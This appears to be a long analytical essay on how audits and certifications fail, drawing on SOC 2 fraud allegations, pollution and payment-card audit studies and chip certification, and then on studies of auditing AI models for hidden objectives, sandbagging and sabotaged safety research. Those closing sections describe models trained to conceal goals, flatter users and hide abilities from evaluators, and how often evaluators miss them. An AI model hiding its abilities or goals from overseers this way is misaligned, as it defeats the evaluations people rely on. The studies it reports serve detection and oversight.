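In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations in the same field often adopt similar departments, job titles and procedures because outsiders expect them, rather than because they make the work more efficient. An organisation that looks proper finds it easier to get money and trust. When the expected procedures fit the daily work badly, organisations cope by "decoupling" the two, so that the formal structure satisfies outsiders while the staff work in their own way. This arrangement is safest when nobody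 looks closely at results. For a school, for example, counting the students who finish a course is much safer than finding out what they learned.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a policy but doesn't follow it. An AI evaluator might require two people to read every suspicious transcript, but skip this when a deadline is near. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows the policy, but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. In the same example, two people would read every suspicious transcript, but neither would be able to recognise a model that is cheating.

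A diligent certifier can catch an evaluator that skips its own procedures, but has no grounds to object if the evaluator follows procedures that are useless. Bromley and Powell call this second problem means–ends decoupling. They expected it to become more common, because closer monitoring makes organisations follow their policies without making the policies more useful.

Michael Power, an accounting professor, criticised auditing itself in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and many other institutions. Auditors could rarely judge medical care or teaching directly, so they checked the systems that managers used to monitor that work, and organisations learned to arrange their work so that it produced records for auditors to check. Power also noticed that it is hard to tell whether an audit has worked, so a scandal usually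 leads to demands for more auditing. The book gives a good account of how audits become a formality, but it interprets cases without measuring anything, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

### The Delve affair

Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, and it marketed the software mainly on speed. Two MIT dropouts founded the company in 2023, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million.

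In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that a publicly accessible spreadsheet linked to their confidential audit reports. The following March, DeepDelver, who claimed to work for one of those customers, published *Delve* (2026), an analysis of the leaked files accusing the company of faking compliance.

The files included 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them contained the same clumsy sentence about security software. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, describes the 493 reports as nearly identical, but DeepDelver's count shows only that they share this sentence. DeepDelver also alleges that customers supplied only a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and an organisation chart, and that everything else came from Delve's template.

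Shared wording is weak evidence of fraud. Delve argues in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that customers adopt a fixed set of controls based on common standards, so their reports naturally overlap. This is reasonable for descriptions of controls, since two companies that use the same precaution may as well describe it in the same words.

It is a much worse explanation for identical test results. The leak included 259 Type II reports, which contain an auditor's test results. According to DeepDelver, all 259 stated that the company had no security incidents, no significant changes to key roles and no departing customers in the audit period, so the auditor could not test the related controls. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word every time. If 95% of companies could truthfully report that no customer had left, the chance that all 259 could do so would be about two in a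 million. At 99%, it would still be only about 7%.

DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's tests and verdict, although the customer had not yet supplied a description, diagram or signature. Delve says that it gives customers a draft to edit, using templates from auditors, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. The verdict is the auditor's main contribution, so it is odd to find one in a draft the customer hasn't finished. But this doesn't prove that the auditor later signed without testing anything. Settling that would require comparing the final reports with the auditors' working papers.

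Delve's public position has shifted since then. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, the chief executive, conceded that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve said it was removing some audit firms from its network, halting any automation involved in audits, and offering customers free re-audits. Kaushik also blamed the leak on an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences. In December, according to DeepDelver, he had told customers that human error made the spreadsheet public. Both accounts could be true, and neither has much bearing on whether the audits were real.

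Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, The Tech reported. Accorp, one of two audit firms that DeepDelver says handled nearly all of Delve's recent customers, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants said it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it did not name. It promised to act against any members who had broken professional standards and to help state regulators deal with unlicensed ones. No regulator or court appears to have published a finding against Delve. Delve's admissions make the criticism of its process more credible, but they are far from an admission of fraud.

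Even if a compliance report were worthless, the company it covers could still be secure. Scape, a Delve customer, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls operated independently of Delve. That may well be true, but a buyer couldn't confirm it from a worthless report.

### The breach at LiteLLM

Five days after DeepDelver's post, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a software package that gives developers access to more than 100 AI models through one interface. The malware collected passwords and cloud credentials from machines that installed it. At the time, LiteLLM's website advertised a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate, according to TechInformed, which cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the certification. Breached.Company (2026) adds that the homepage credited the badges to Delve, though it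 gives the SOC 2 report as Type I. The link to Delve seems real. In *LiteLLM + Vanta* (Dholakia), LiteLLM's chief executive announced that the company would get recertified with another vendor's help, but did not mention Delve.

Still, the breach is poor evidence that Delve's work was empty. The attackers got in through Trivy, another company's security scanner, which someone had compromised a few days earlier. LiteLLM said it had made the damage worse by sharing one build environment across tasks, storing permanent release credentials there, and not pinning Trivy to a specific version. A careful auditor might have objected to some of this, but an honest one might also have missed it, or had no reason to look if the release system was outside the audit's scope.

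### How checking turns into paperwork

The company under audit normally chooses and pays the auditor, while the buyers who will rely on the report have no say. Many companies want a SOC 2 report because a sale depends on it, so a quick, clean report suits them better than a thorough one. In describing its process, Delve offers the reassurance that auditors "do not work for Delve" but for the customer, which is the usual conflict of interest in the business. A randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, which the next section covers, tested what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

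Software vendors can create another conflict of interest, because an audit firm that gets most of its clients from one vendor has a strong reason not to annoy it. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists contract terms that threaten an auditor's independence. Some vendors set the audit fee as part of a package or fix the deadline. Others charge the auditor for access to evidence, or forbid the two firms to disparage each other. DeepDelver's employer was first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2. After it mentioned a competitor, the price fell to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack). Even if the whole fee had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the company received an automated scan instead.

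The audited company also chooses the scope, as SK Telecom and KT did. A badge on a website doesn't show how much the scope differs between companies. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, objects to such badges for this reason in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, and points out that SOC 2 is not a certification.

Auditors tend to check documents because results are much harder to verify. An auditor can confirm in minutes that a company has a plan for responding to attacks, but learning whether the plan works requires an attack or a realistic drill. If no incident happens during the audit period, the auditor may properly report "no exceptions" and add that nobody could test the control. Even an honest Type II report can therefore include precautions that no one has seen working. An auditor of AI evaluators would face the same problem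 and could read an evaluator's procedure for handling a dangerous model without ever seeing the evaluator find one.

If DeepDelver's experience is typical, many buyers then file the report unread. Quite a few large companies never opened the report from DeepDelver's employer and just ticked an internal box. Chio, who runs a company that sells tools for vetting suppliers, makes the same complaint. There doesn't appear to be a survey of how many buyers read these reports. DeepDelver also met stricter buyers, who asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and the employer lost several deals because it couldn't give convincing answers. Buyers like these give companies a reason to pay for a real audit. But even a careful buyer usually sees one report at a time, which makes it hard to tell whether the report was copied from a template.

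Automation makes compliance theatre easier. A document that takes days to prepare is some evidence that the company did the work. But software can produce board minutes, risk assessments and training records in seconds, so careless companies will have them as well as careful ones, and the likelihood ratio of such documents falls towards 1. Automation can also improve an audit, since software that reads security settings directly from a company's systems provides better evidence than a folder of screenshots.

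DeepDelver describes a product that worked this way, with ready-made board meeting minutes, ten default risks, and a public page of security measures that the customer could publish before doing anything. Delve says these were templates for customers to correct. Its software also filled in the questionnaires that buyers send to suppliers. Both sides agree it answered about 70% of one questionnaire, which Kaushik cites as proof that the AI works. DeepDelver objects that the software drew on the unedited templates, so its answers to the buyer included backup drills and a penetration test that had never happened.

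### What the accountants have done

Even if proven, fraud by one intermediary would not show that ordinary SOC 2 work is empty. All the leaked reports came from one vendor's files, so they aren't evidence of how other audit firms behave. Pawlicki said that most SOC 2 reports are done properly, though she gave no figures and the AICPA has an interest in the answer.

Honest audits also prompt repairs. Sean Linton, who chairs an AICPA working group on SOC 2, says in the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* that companies which care about security treat an auditor's findings as a chance to improve. Some repairs happen earlier, when a company discovers a wrong setting while preparing for the audit. This effect is plausible and fits Liu's finding that clients had fewer breaches after regulators inspected their auditors, but it depends on the company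 expecting a real examination.

The profession knew about the problem before DeepDelver's post. In that article, published in February 2026, another member of the working group complained that any five reports from some providers were the same apart from the client's logo. According to Grant Thornton, the AICPA had also noticed that some software vendors listed auditors who did not appear to hold a licence. In April, Pawlicki said a boilerplate report signed by someone with no involvement had "zero value".

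The AICPA's main tool is peer review, in which outside accountants examine a sample of an audit firm's work. In May it told reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough evidence, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. When the risk looks high, for example if a firm works implausibly fast, reviewers may compare several engagements, often about five. If the firm has used identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests regardless of the client, the work is "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its quality system or pay for outside reviews. AICPA staff also planned to begin contacting the leaders of relevant reviews on 1 June.

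Comparing a firm's reports is a sensible way to detect templates. If a firm used the same template for half of its clients, a random sample of five files would include at least two templated reports about 81% of the time. If it used the template for a fifth of its clients, the figure would be about 26%, so reviewers will often miss firms that cut corners selectively.

A new firm's first peer review is also ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols, as the security company Lema AI points out, and the firm can sign many quick reports in that time. Unlicensed auditors may never enrol. The reviewer judges whether the accountant followed professional standards, which is a good way to find policy–practice decoupling but reveals little about whether the client's controls would stop an attacker.

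The AICPA is also exploring a "SOC Quality Center" that could serve as a badge of quality for audit firms. This closely resembles the pattern Power described, where doubts about one layer of checking lead to another layer. The badge's value would depend on what firms have to do to get it.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has tried compulsory audits of AI. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

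This is better than a process certificate in one way, because the auditor has to measure something the tool does. But the law leaves the most important choice, whether an audit is needed, to the employer. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer can conclude that it needs no audit because its recruiters give enough weight to other factors.

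*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no published audit might be ignoring the rules, might have decided that they don't apply, or might not use such a tool. An employer whose audit goes badly also has a reason to withhold it, so the published audits may be unusually flattering.

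For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law or studied it. The interviewees said that auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and that there was disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential noncompliance. This was in effect a backcheck, a second examination of cases that someone else has already judged, and without it no one would know how little the city's review had caught. The department otherwise relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's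 helpline about these tools never reached the right place.

Better enforcement would get more employers to publish audits, but Bromley and Powell's second problem would remain. The calculation required by Local Law 144 leaves out age and disability, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could produce perfect ratios. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish terrible results every year, keep using the tool and still comply, although it might well be violating other laws against discrimination.

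## What happens when auditors and inspectors in other fields are tested?

Researchers in a few fields have measured what examiners miss by planting flaws, repeating the examiners' measurements, or tracking what later happened to patients and products. Most of these examiners had some kind of official approval, so the studies come closer than the evidence on breaches to showing whether approval predicts good examination.

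### Planted flaws in an online shop

A council formed by the major card brands maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which online shops must follow if they take card payments. Every three months, each shop must complete a questionnaire about its security and pass a scan, in which a company's software probes the shop's website from outside. The council publishes a list of approved scanning companies. Only shops with more than about a million transactions a year may also need an on-site audit.

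Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested these scans with a fake shop. They built 35 security flaws into software that real shops use. An outside scan could find at most 29 of them, because the other six concerned how the shop stored data internally. The rules require a shop to fix 26 of those 29 before it gets a certificate.

The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four approved and two not, as ordinary customers would. Each company first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers then fixed only what the company demanded, ordered another scan, and counted the flaws that remained when the shop passed. All six companies failed the shop in its original state but later certified a version with serious flaws.

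| Scanner | Approved | Price | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left in the certified shop | Flaws found but allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 | 4 |
| 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 | 7 |

The scanners' detection rates ranged from 24% to 72%. Price was a poor guide to quality, since the shop that passed the $250 scanner's test had fewer remaining flaws than the one that passed the $2,995 scanner's test. Scanners 1 and 4 gave the same results because Scanner 4 runs on Scanner 1's system.

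Some of the missed flaws are hard for any software to find. None of the six payment-card scanners found the two SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker type database commands into a login form. The researchers also tried four general-purpose web scanners on flaws like these. The two commercial ones found nothing, and one of the two free ones found only one of the SQL injection flaws. The payment-card scanners did probe the site, since the shop's logs show that each sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests.

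A lack of skill can't explain why scanners allowed flaws they had found. All six noticed that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, which should mean automatic failure under the council's guidelines, but only Scanners 2 and 5 insisted on a fix. (The rules didn't require a fix for two of the flaws that each lenient scanner allowed, so the last column of the table slightly overstates the problem.) Rahaman and colleagues point out that a shop pays for the scan and wants to pass, so a strict company may lose customers.

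The study shows little about how often scanners raise false alarms, because it tested them on a single shop full of real flaws. Scanner 2, which found the most flaws, also mistook the shop's currency menu for an SQL injection weakness, and the researchers had to change working code to clear the warning.

It is unclear whether approved scanners are better than unapproved ones. The approved scanners found between 16 and 21 flaws and the two unapproved ones found 7 and 16, but Rahaman and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from so few companies. It is more surprising that the approved companies did fairly badly, because to get approved each had to pay a fee and pass an earlier test with planted flaws, on a site that the council supervises.

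The council told the researchers that it tries to stop companies from gaming its test, for example by changing the test sites. A company might learn which flaws the council tends to plant and build a scanner that finds few others. A company could also show in the test that it can find a flaw, then later choose not to fail a paying customer for it. The council removes or warns companies after complaints, but a customer who has received an undeserved certificate has little reason to complain. Some scanning companies also forbid customers to publish test results, so the paper does not name them.

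Rahaman and colleagues also checked 1,203 real websites that take card payments and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. This is weaker evidence than the fake-shop experiment, because the researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan. The most common serious flaw, found on 63% of the sites, was a missing check on scripts loaded from elsewhere. Only Scanner 2 had caught this flaw in the fake shop.

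Certification still made the fake shop safer every time. The researchers had to fix 21 flaws to satisfy Scanner 2 and three to satisfy even the most lenient scanner. But the certificate would not help a customer pick out a safe shop. The experiment did not cover on-site audits, which might catch more flaws.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

If examiners are lenient because of who pays them, changing who pays should change what they report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India.

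Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits the plant three times, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the regulator. The firms must be certified, and each team must have four members with specified degrees. The regulator recertifies the team every two years. A team may audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years running. A firm that files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate.

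The plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and kept the rest under the existing one.

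| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated fee | A central fund pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Backchecks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings match the backchecks |

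Random assignment stopped plants from choosing a lenient auditor. The fixed fee covered the cost of real measurements and did not depend on the results. The backchecks, typically about 10 days after the audit, gave auditors reason to fear that someone would notice an invented reading. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned the highest rate, and the least accurate quarter earned the lowest.

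Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise backchecks at a sample of plants under the usual system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot from their boilers, but the backchecks found that 59% did. The auditors had also placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the backchecks found only 19%. They seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

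Across all pollutants, about 56% of the backcheck readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors reported about 84% as legal. They therefore reported at most about 35% of the violations, and fewer if any of the violations they reported were false alarms. Roughly a third of the readings they reported as legal were over the limit.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. By the same calculation, the detection rate was up to 86%, and about one in 12 readings reported as legal was illegal.

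Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. The gains therefore did not come from better auditors replacing worse ones. Each firm had the same certificate under both systems, so certification can't explain the difference either. This is probably the clearest evidence in any field that certified examiners can do good or terrible work depending on the terms of the job.

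Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The fall was mostly in water pollution and was concentrated among the dirtiest plants. The estimate for air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

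The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit at least tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%, so mainly the worst polluters had reason to fear honest reports. The average fall also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

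Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and some changes would probably not work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee without backchecks can keep the extra money and continue making up numbers. With backchecks but no random assignment, an auditor could still win business by being known as lenient.

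There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus and the backchecks each made auditors more accurate. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck also became more accurate at plants under the usual system, presumably because they realised that someone might check there too. But neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have changed at the same time.

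About 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit in a typical year, and the most polluting plants may have been the most likely not to file. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and backcheckers might eventually collude. They roughly estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but this depends on strong assumptions about the harm that pollution does.

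### Which factory auditors report more

Big brands hire auditors to check that their suppliers' factories follow codes of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined which auditors report more violations. According to the researchers' 2021 summary, they analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, were all men, or were paid by the supplier instead of the buyer.

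*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an earlier account of the work, describes the auditors who report more violations as more stringent. A count of reported violations can't prove this natural reading, because nobody checked how many violations there really were. Highly trained auditors might find more real problems or write up more trivial ones. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might run better factories. A returning team might have grown too friendly with the managers, or the managers might have fixed what the team found last time.

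A randomised experiment in Gujarat makes the finding about payment more credible, because it linked false reports to payment by the audited plant, among other factors. The finding about training matters because it gives at least some evidence for process requirements that a certifier can easily verify, namely an auditor's training and experience. Meeting such requirements doesn't guarantee accurate reports, since auditors in Gujarat filed false ones even though they needed specified degrees.

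### Accredited hospitals

The evidence is most favourable for hospital accreditation. Accreditors visit hospitals and judge them against standards on things such as how staff assess and treat patients. Hospitals record deaths and readmissions whether or not they are accredited, so researchers can check whether accredited hospitals do better.

*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of how accreditation affects patients. Fifteen reported a benefit, five found none, and none found overall harm. These results are encouraging, but counting studies gives a weak one as much weight as a strong one, and researchers may be more inclined to publish favourable results. The studies that linked accreditation to lower death rates covered only two programmes, one American and one Danish.

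Several of those studies compared hospitals that met most of the accreditor's standards with hospitals that met fewer, so they provide more evidence about compliance scores than about accreditation itself. If a hospital's compliance score predicts its death rate, publishing the score would be more useful to patients than publishing only a pass, which doesn't distinguish excellent hospitals from barely adequate ones.

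Two Korean studies also link accreditation to better outcomes. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* looked at heart attack patients and found results much like those of an earlier Danish study, in which patients at hospitals that complied well with the standards were less likely to die within 30 days but just as likely to need urgent readmission. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* compared the same hospitals before and after they gained accreditation in 2014, and found that fewer patients died within 30 days of a heart attack or stroke afterwards.

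This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned accreditation at random, and well-run hospitals may find it easier to meet the standards. The before-and-after study avoids that problem by following the same hospitals, but treatment for heart attacks and strokes might have improved over the same period anyway. The study also found lower death rates at hospitals that met the criteria for patient care itself, as one would expect if the content of the standard matters.

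### A flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

Secure elements are chips that store secret keys in passports, bank cards and login devices, and they must protect those keys even if a thief has the chip. Many go through Common Criteria, an international certification scheme in which an accredited laboratory attacks the product and a public body issues the certificate. Laboratories test secure elements at or near the scheme's most demanding level.

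In September 2024, Roche reported in *EUCLEAK* that a flaw in the cryptographic software on chips from Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers, had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria security evaluations. When an affected chip signs a message, it does a calculation with a secret number, and the time each step takes depends on that number. Someone with an electromagnetic probe can record the timing and work out the chip's secret key. Infineon had tried to prevent this by disguising the secret number with a random one, but the random number was too short.

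The attack requires a few minutes with the device, expensive equipment, considerable skill and up to a day of computing. Roche demonstrated it on a YubiKey, a popular device for logging in securely, and could make a working copy of its login key. NinjaLab, the firm where Roche works, lists every YubiKey 5 with firmware older than 5.7 as vulnerable. Users can't update the firmware.

The laboratories could read the software's source code, while Roche had to infer how it worked by measuring the signals from a similar chip. But Roche could spend as long as necessary on a single question. The work began in early 2022 and included long breaks. Roche considered it finished in the summer of 2023 but returned to it the next year. An evaluator with a customer waiting is unlikely to have that much time for one question.

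Eighty failures in a row tell us something even if we don't know what the laboratories did. If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been less than 2%. Either each evaluation's chance was much lower than 5%, or the evaluations were far from independent. The second seems very likely to be at least part of the explanation. Many of the evaluations covered new versions of the same chips and software. Roche found no earlier published attack of this kind on the algorithm, which many experts considered safe. Laboratories that share methods and assumptions tend to overlook the same things, so another evaluation of the same sort would have added very little.

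The evaluations may still be useful. The public hears about flaws that laboratories miss, but rarely about those they catch before a chip goes on sale. Roche advises people to keep using the affected devices, because they still protect against far more common attacks. Roche also turned down an offer to test Infineon's repair, saying the laboratories could check it better with the source code. The certification scheme did respond once someone else had found the flaw. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's information security agency were affected and needed recertification with updated software.

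*sec-certs* (2023) used software to analyse tens of thousands of documents from Common Criteria certifications, and matched the certified products to a public database of known vulnerabilities. Products that met certain security requirements tended to have fewer and less severe known vulnerabilities. Some parts of the process therefore seem to indicate how secure a product is, although these products may also be simpler or attract fewer researchers looking for flaws. The study also notes that outsiders have repeatedly found critical flaws in products certified at high levels.

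### When approval tracked results

Approval matched results most closely in hospitals, where the standards cover the care that keeps patients alive and the outcome is easy to count. It matched them least in Gujarat under the usual system, where certified auditors reported at most about a third of violations. Several of Gujarat's rules, such as the limit on how long a firm could audit one plant, were meant to protect auditors' independence, but they failed because each plant still chose its auditor.

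The examiners in these studies failed in two ways that need different remedies. Some knew about a problem, or could easily have found it, and let it pass. Gujarat's auditors did this, as did the scanners that certified a shop with an exposed database. Better incentives and backchecks can fix this fairly quickly. Other examiners, such as the chip laboratories and the scanners that missed SQL injection, looked for problems but failed to find them. Paying them differently would help only if it paid for more time or better examiners.

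Backchecks have the same limit. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same techniques. This was well suited to exposing invented numbers, but it would not have revealed a pollutant that the techniques couldn't detect. Similarly, a second AI evaluator who reruns the first one's tests could catch careless or dishonest work, but would probably miss any dangerous behaviour that those tests don't bring out. Finding that behaviour would require different methods and the freedom to follow a hunch, as Roche had.

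It also matters whether the reviewer inspects the thing itself or only the file. A reviewer who read one Gujarat audit report would have seen a complete set of plausible readings. Comparing hundreds of reports might have raised suspicion because so many readings fell just below the limit, much as identical wording revealed the templates in the leaked SOC 2 reports. But the reviewer would have had to visit the chimney to find out what the plant was really emitting.

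Still, the evidence supports reviewing examiners in some form. The Gujarat experiment and Liu's weaker result on inspections of American auditors suggest that examiners work harder when they expect someone competent to check their work.

How far this carries over to AI depends on why AI evaluators miss things. Gujarat's auditors had to report numbers that any competent team could measure, and mostly they needed a reason to be honest. METR probably already has that reason because it takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers still decide whom to invite and how much access to give. Having a public body assign AI evaluators, as some have proposed, would address that conflict of interest. It would help less if an evaluator, like the chip laboratories, is honest and well qualified but doesn't know where to look. A test with planted flaws can reveal that weakness, but only if the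 organiser keeps changing the flaws. An evaluator that passes may still be lenient with a customer, as happened with the payment-card scanners.

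## How often do AI evaluators catch dangerous behaviour?

Nobody knows how often AI evaluators catch dangerous behaviour in models that companies release. Researchers have measured detection rates, but only for artificial problems that they planted and then asked people or AI systems to find. In the two largest experiments described here, average rates ranged from about 17% to 58%, depending on what the researchers hid and what tools the searchers had.

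The public record includes real problems that evaluators have found in commercial models, but nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. Comparing evaluators shows how much a result depends on who runs the test and how, though two evaluators can agree and both be wrong.

### Finding a hidden goal

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model seeks a high score by means its makers did not intend. Four teams then examined the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging, but with only four teams the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence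 of how they would do on another.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, training four models with each behaviour, 56 in all. The behaviours included constantly flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and presenting fake solutions to impossible programming problems as complete. The researchers also trained each model not to admit to its behaviour.

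The researchers used an AI agent as the searcher because people can't repeat a search once they know the answer. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Kind of access | Success rate |
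|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Conversation | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | Conversation | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | Control over the format of the input | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write the user's side of many conversations | Control over the format of the input | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the start of many of the model's replies | Control over the format of the input | 51.6% |
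| Chat, plus "honesty steering", which alters the model's internal activity | Model internals | 22.3% |

Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did not reliably help. On models that were relatively easy to examine, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. In the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

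The agent often made poor use of useful tools. When the researchers let it continue raw text without a helper, it didn't try this in two thirds of its runs. Other tools distracted it. With Petri's reports, the agent noticed in 41 of 64 runs that a model deferred to users, up from 17 with chat alone. But it noticed another model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60, partly because it followed the reports' suggestions instead of exploring for itself.

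The success rates are generous in some ways. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. Because there were no models without planted behaviours, the test can't measure false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that emerge by themselves. However, a stronger agent would probably have found more.

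### Telling dangerous models from harmless ones

A test is much harder when it includes harmless models, because the evaluator can no longer assume that every oddity is a sign of the behaviour they are looking for. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, with researchers from Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A model sandbags when it hides its true abilities in a test, which could make it look less dangerous than it is.

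One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged and three were harmless, though some of the harmless ones showed odd behaviour that made them look suspicious. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

The team classified only one of the five models correctly, whereas tossing a coin for each would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. It caught one sandbagging model, missed the other, and was more than 90% sure that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging. The team was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the sandbagging model it had missed. It also had a tool for finding signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Relying on this tool would have led to somewhat better predictions, but the team didn't trust it enough.

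The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer brought out its full ability, and the team identified it as sandbagging. But the team also became less suspicious of the other sandbagging model, which it had correctly flagged before, and it still wrongly flagged two harmless ones. In the end, it judged two of the five models correctly. More time might have helped, since later analysis indicated that the same kind of training would have exposed the other sandbagging model too.

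Taylor and colleagues point out that they can't estimate a detection rate from so few models and a single team. The models were also especially hard to judge because people had built them to fool the evaluators. Still, the experiment shows that a team with weeks of working time and the backing of a government institute can be confidently wrong. It also suggests that developers may be able to restore hidden abilities without knowing which models are hiding them. Training on correct answers always restored these abilities, but it was an unreliable way to identify the models that had hidden them, because harmless models sometimes improved too.

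### Spotting sabotaged research

AI developers increasingly use AI for research, including safety research, and a dangerous model could try to corrupt it. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang et al., 2026) tested whether auditors would notice. A human researcher, standing in for the AI, completed ten safety experiments honestly, then repeated nine of them (three of them twice) while trying to reach a wrong conclusion without getting caught.

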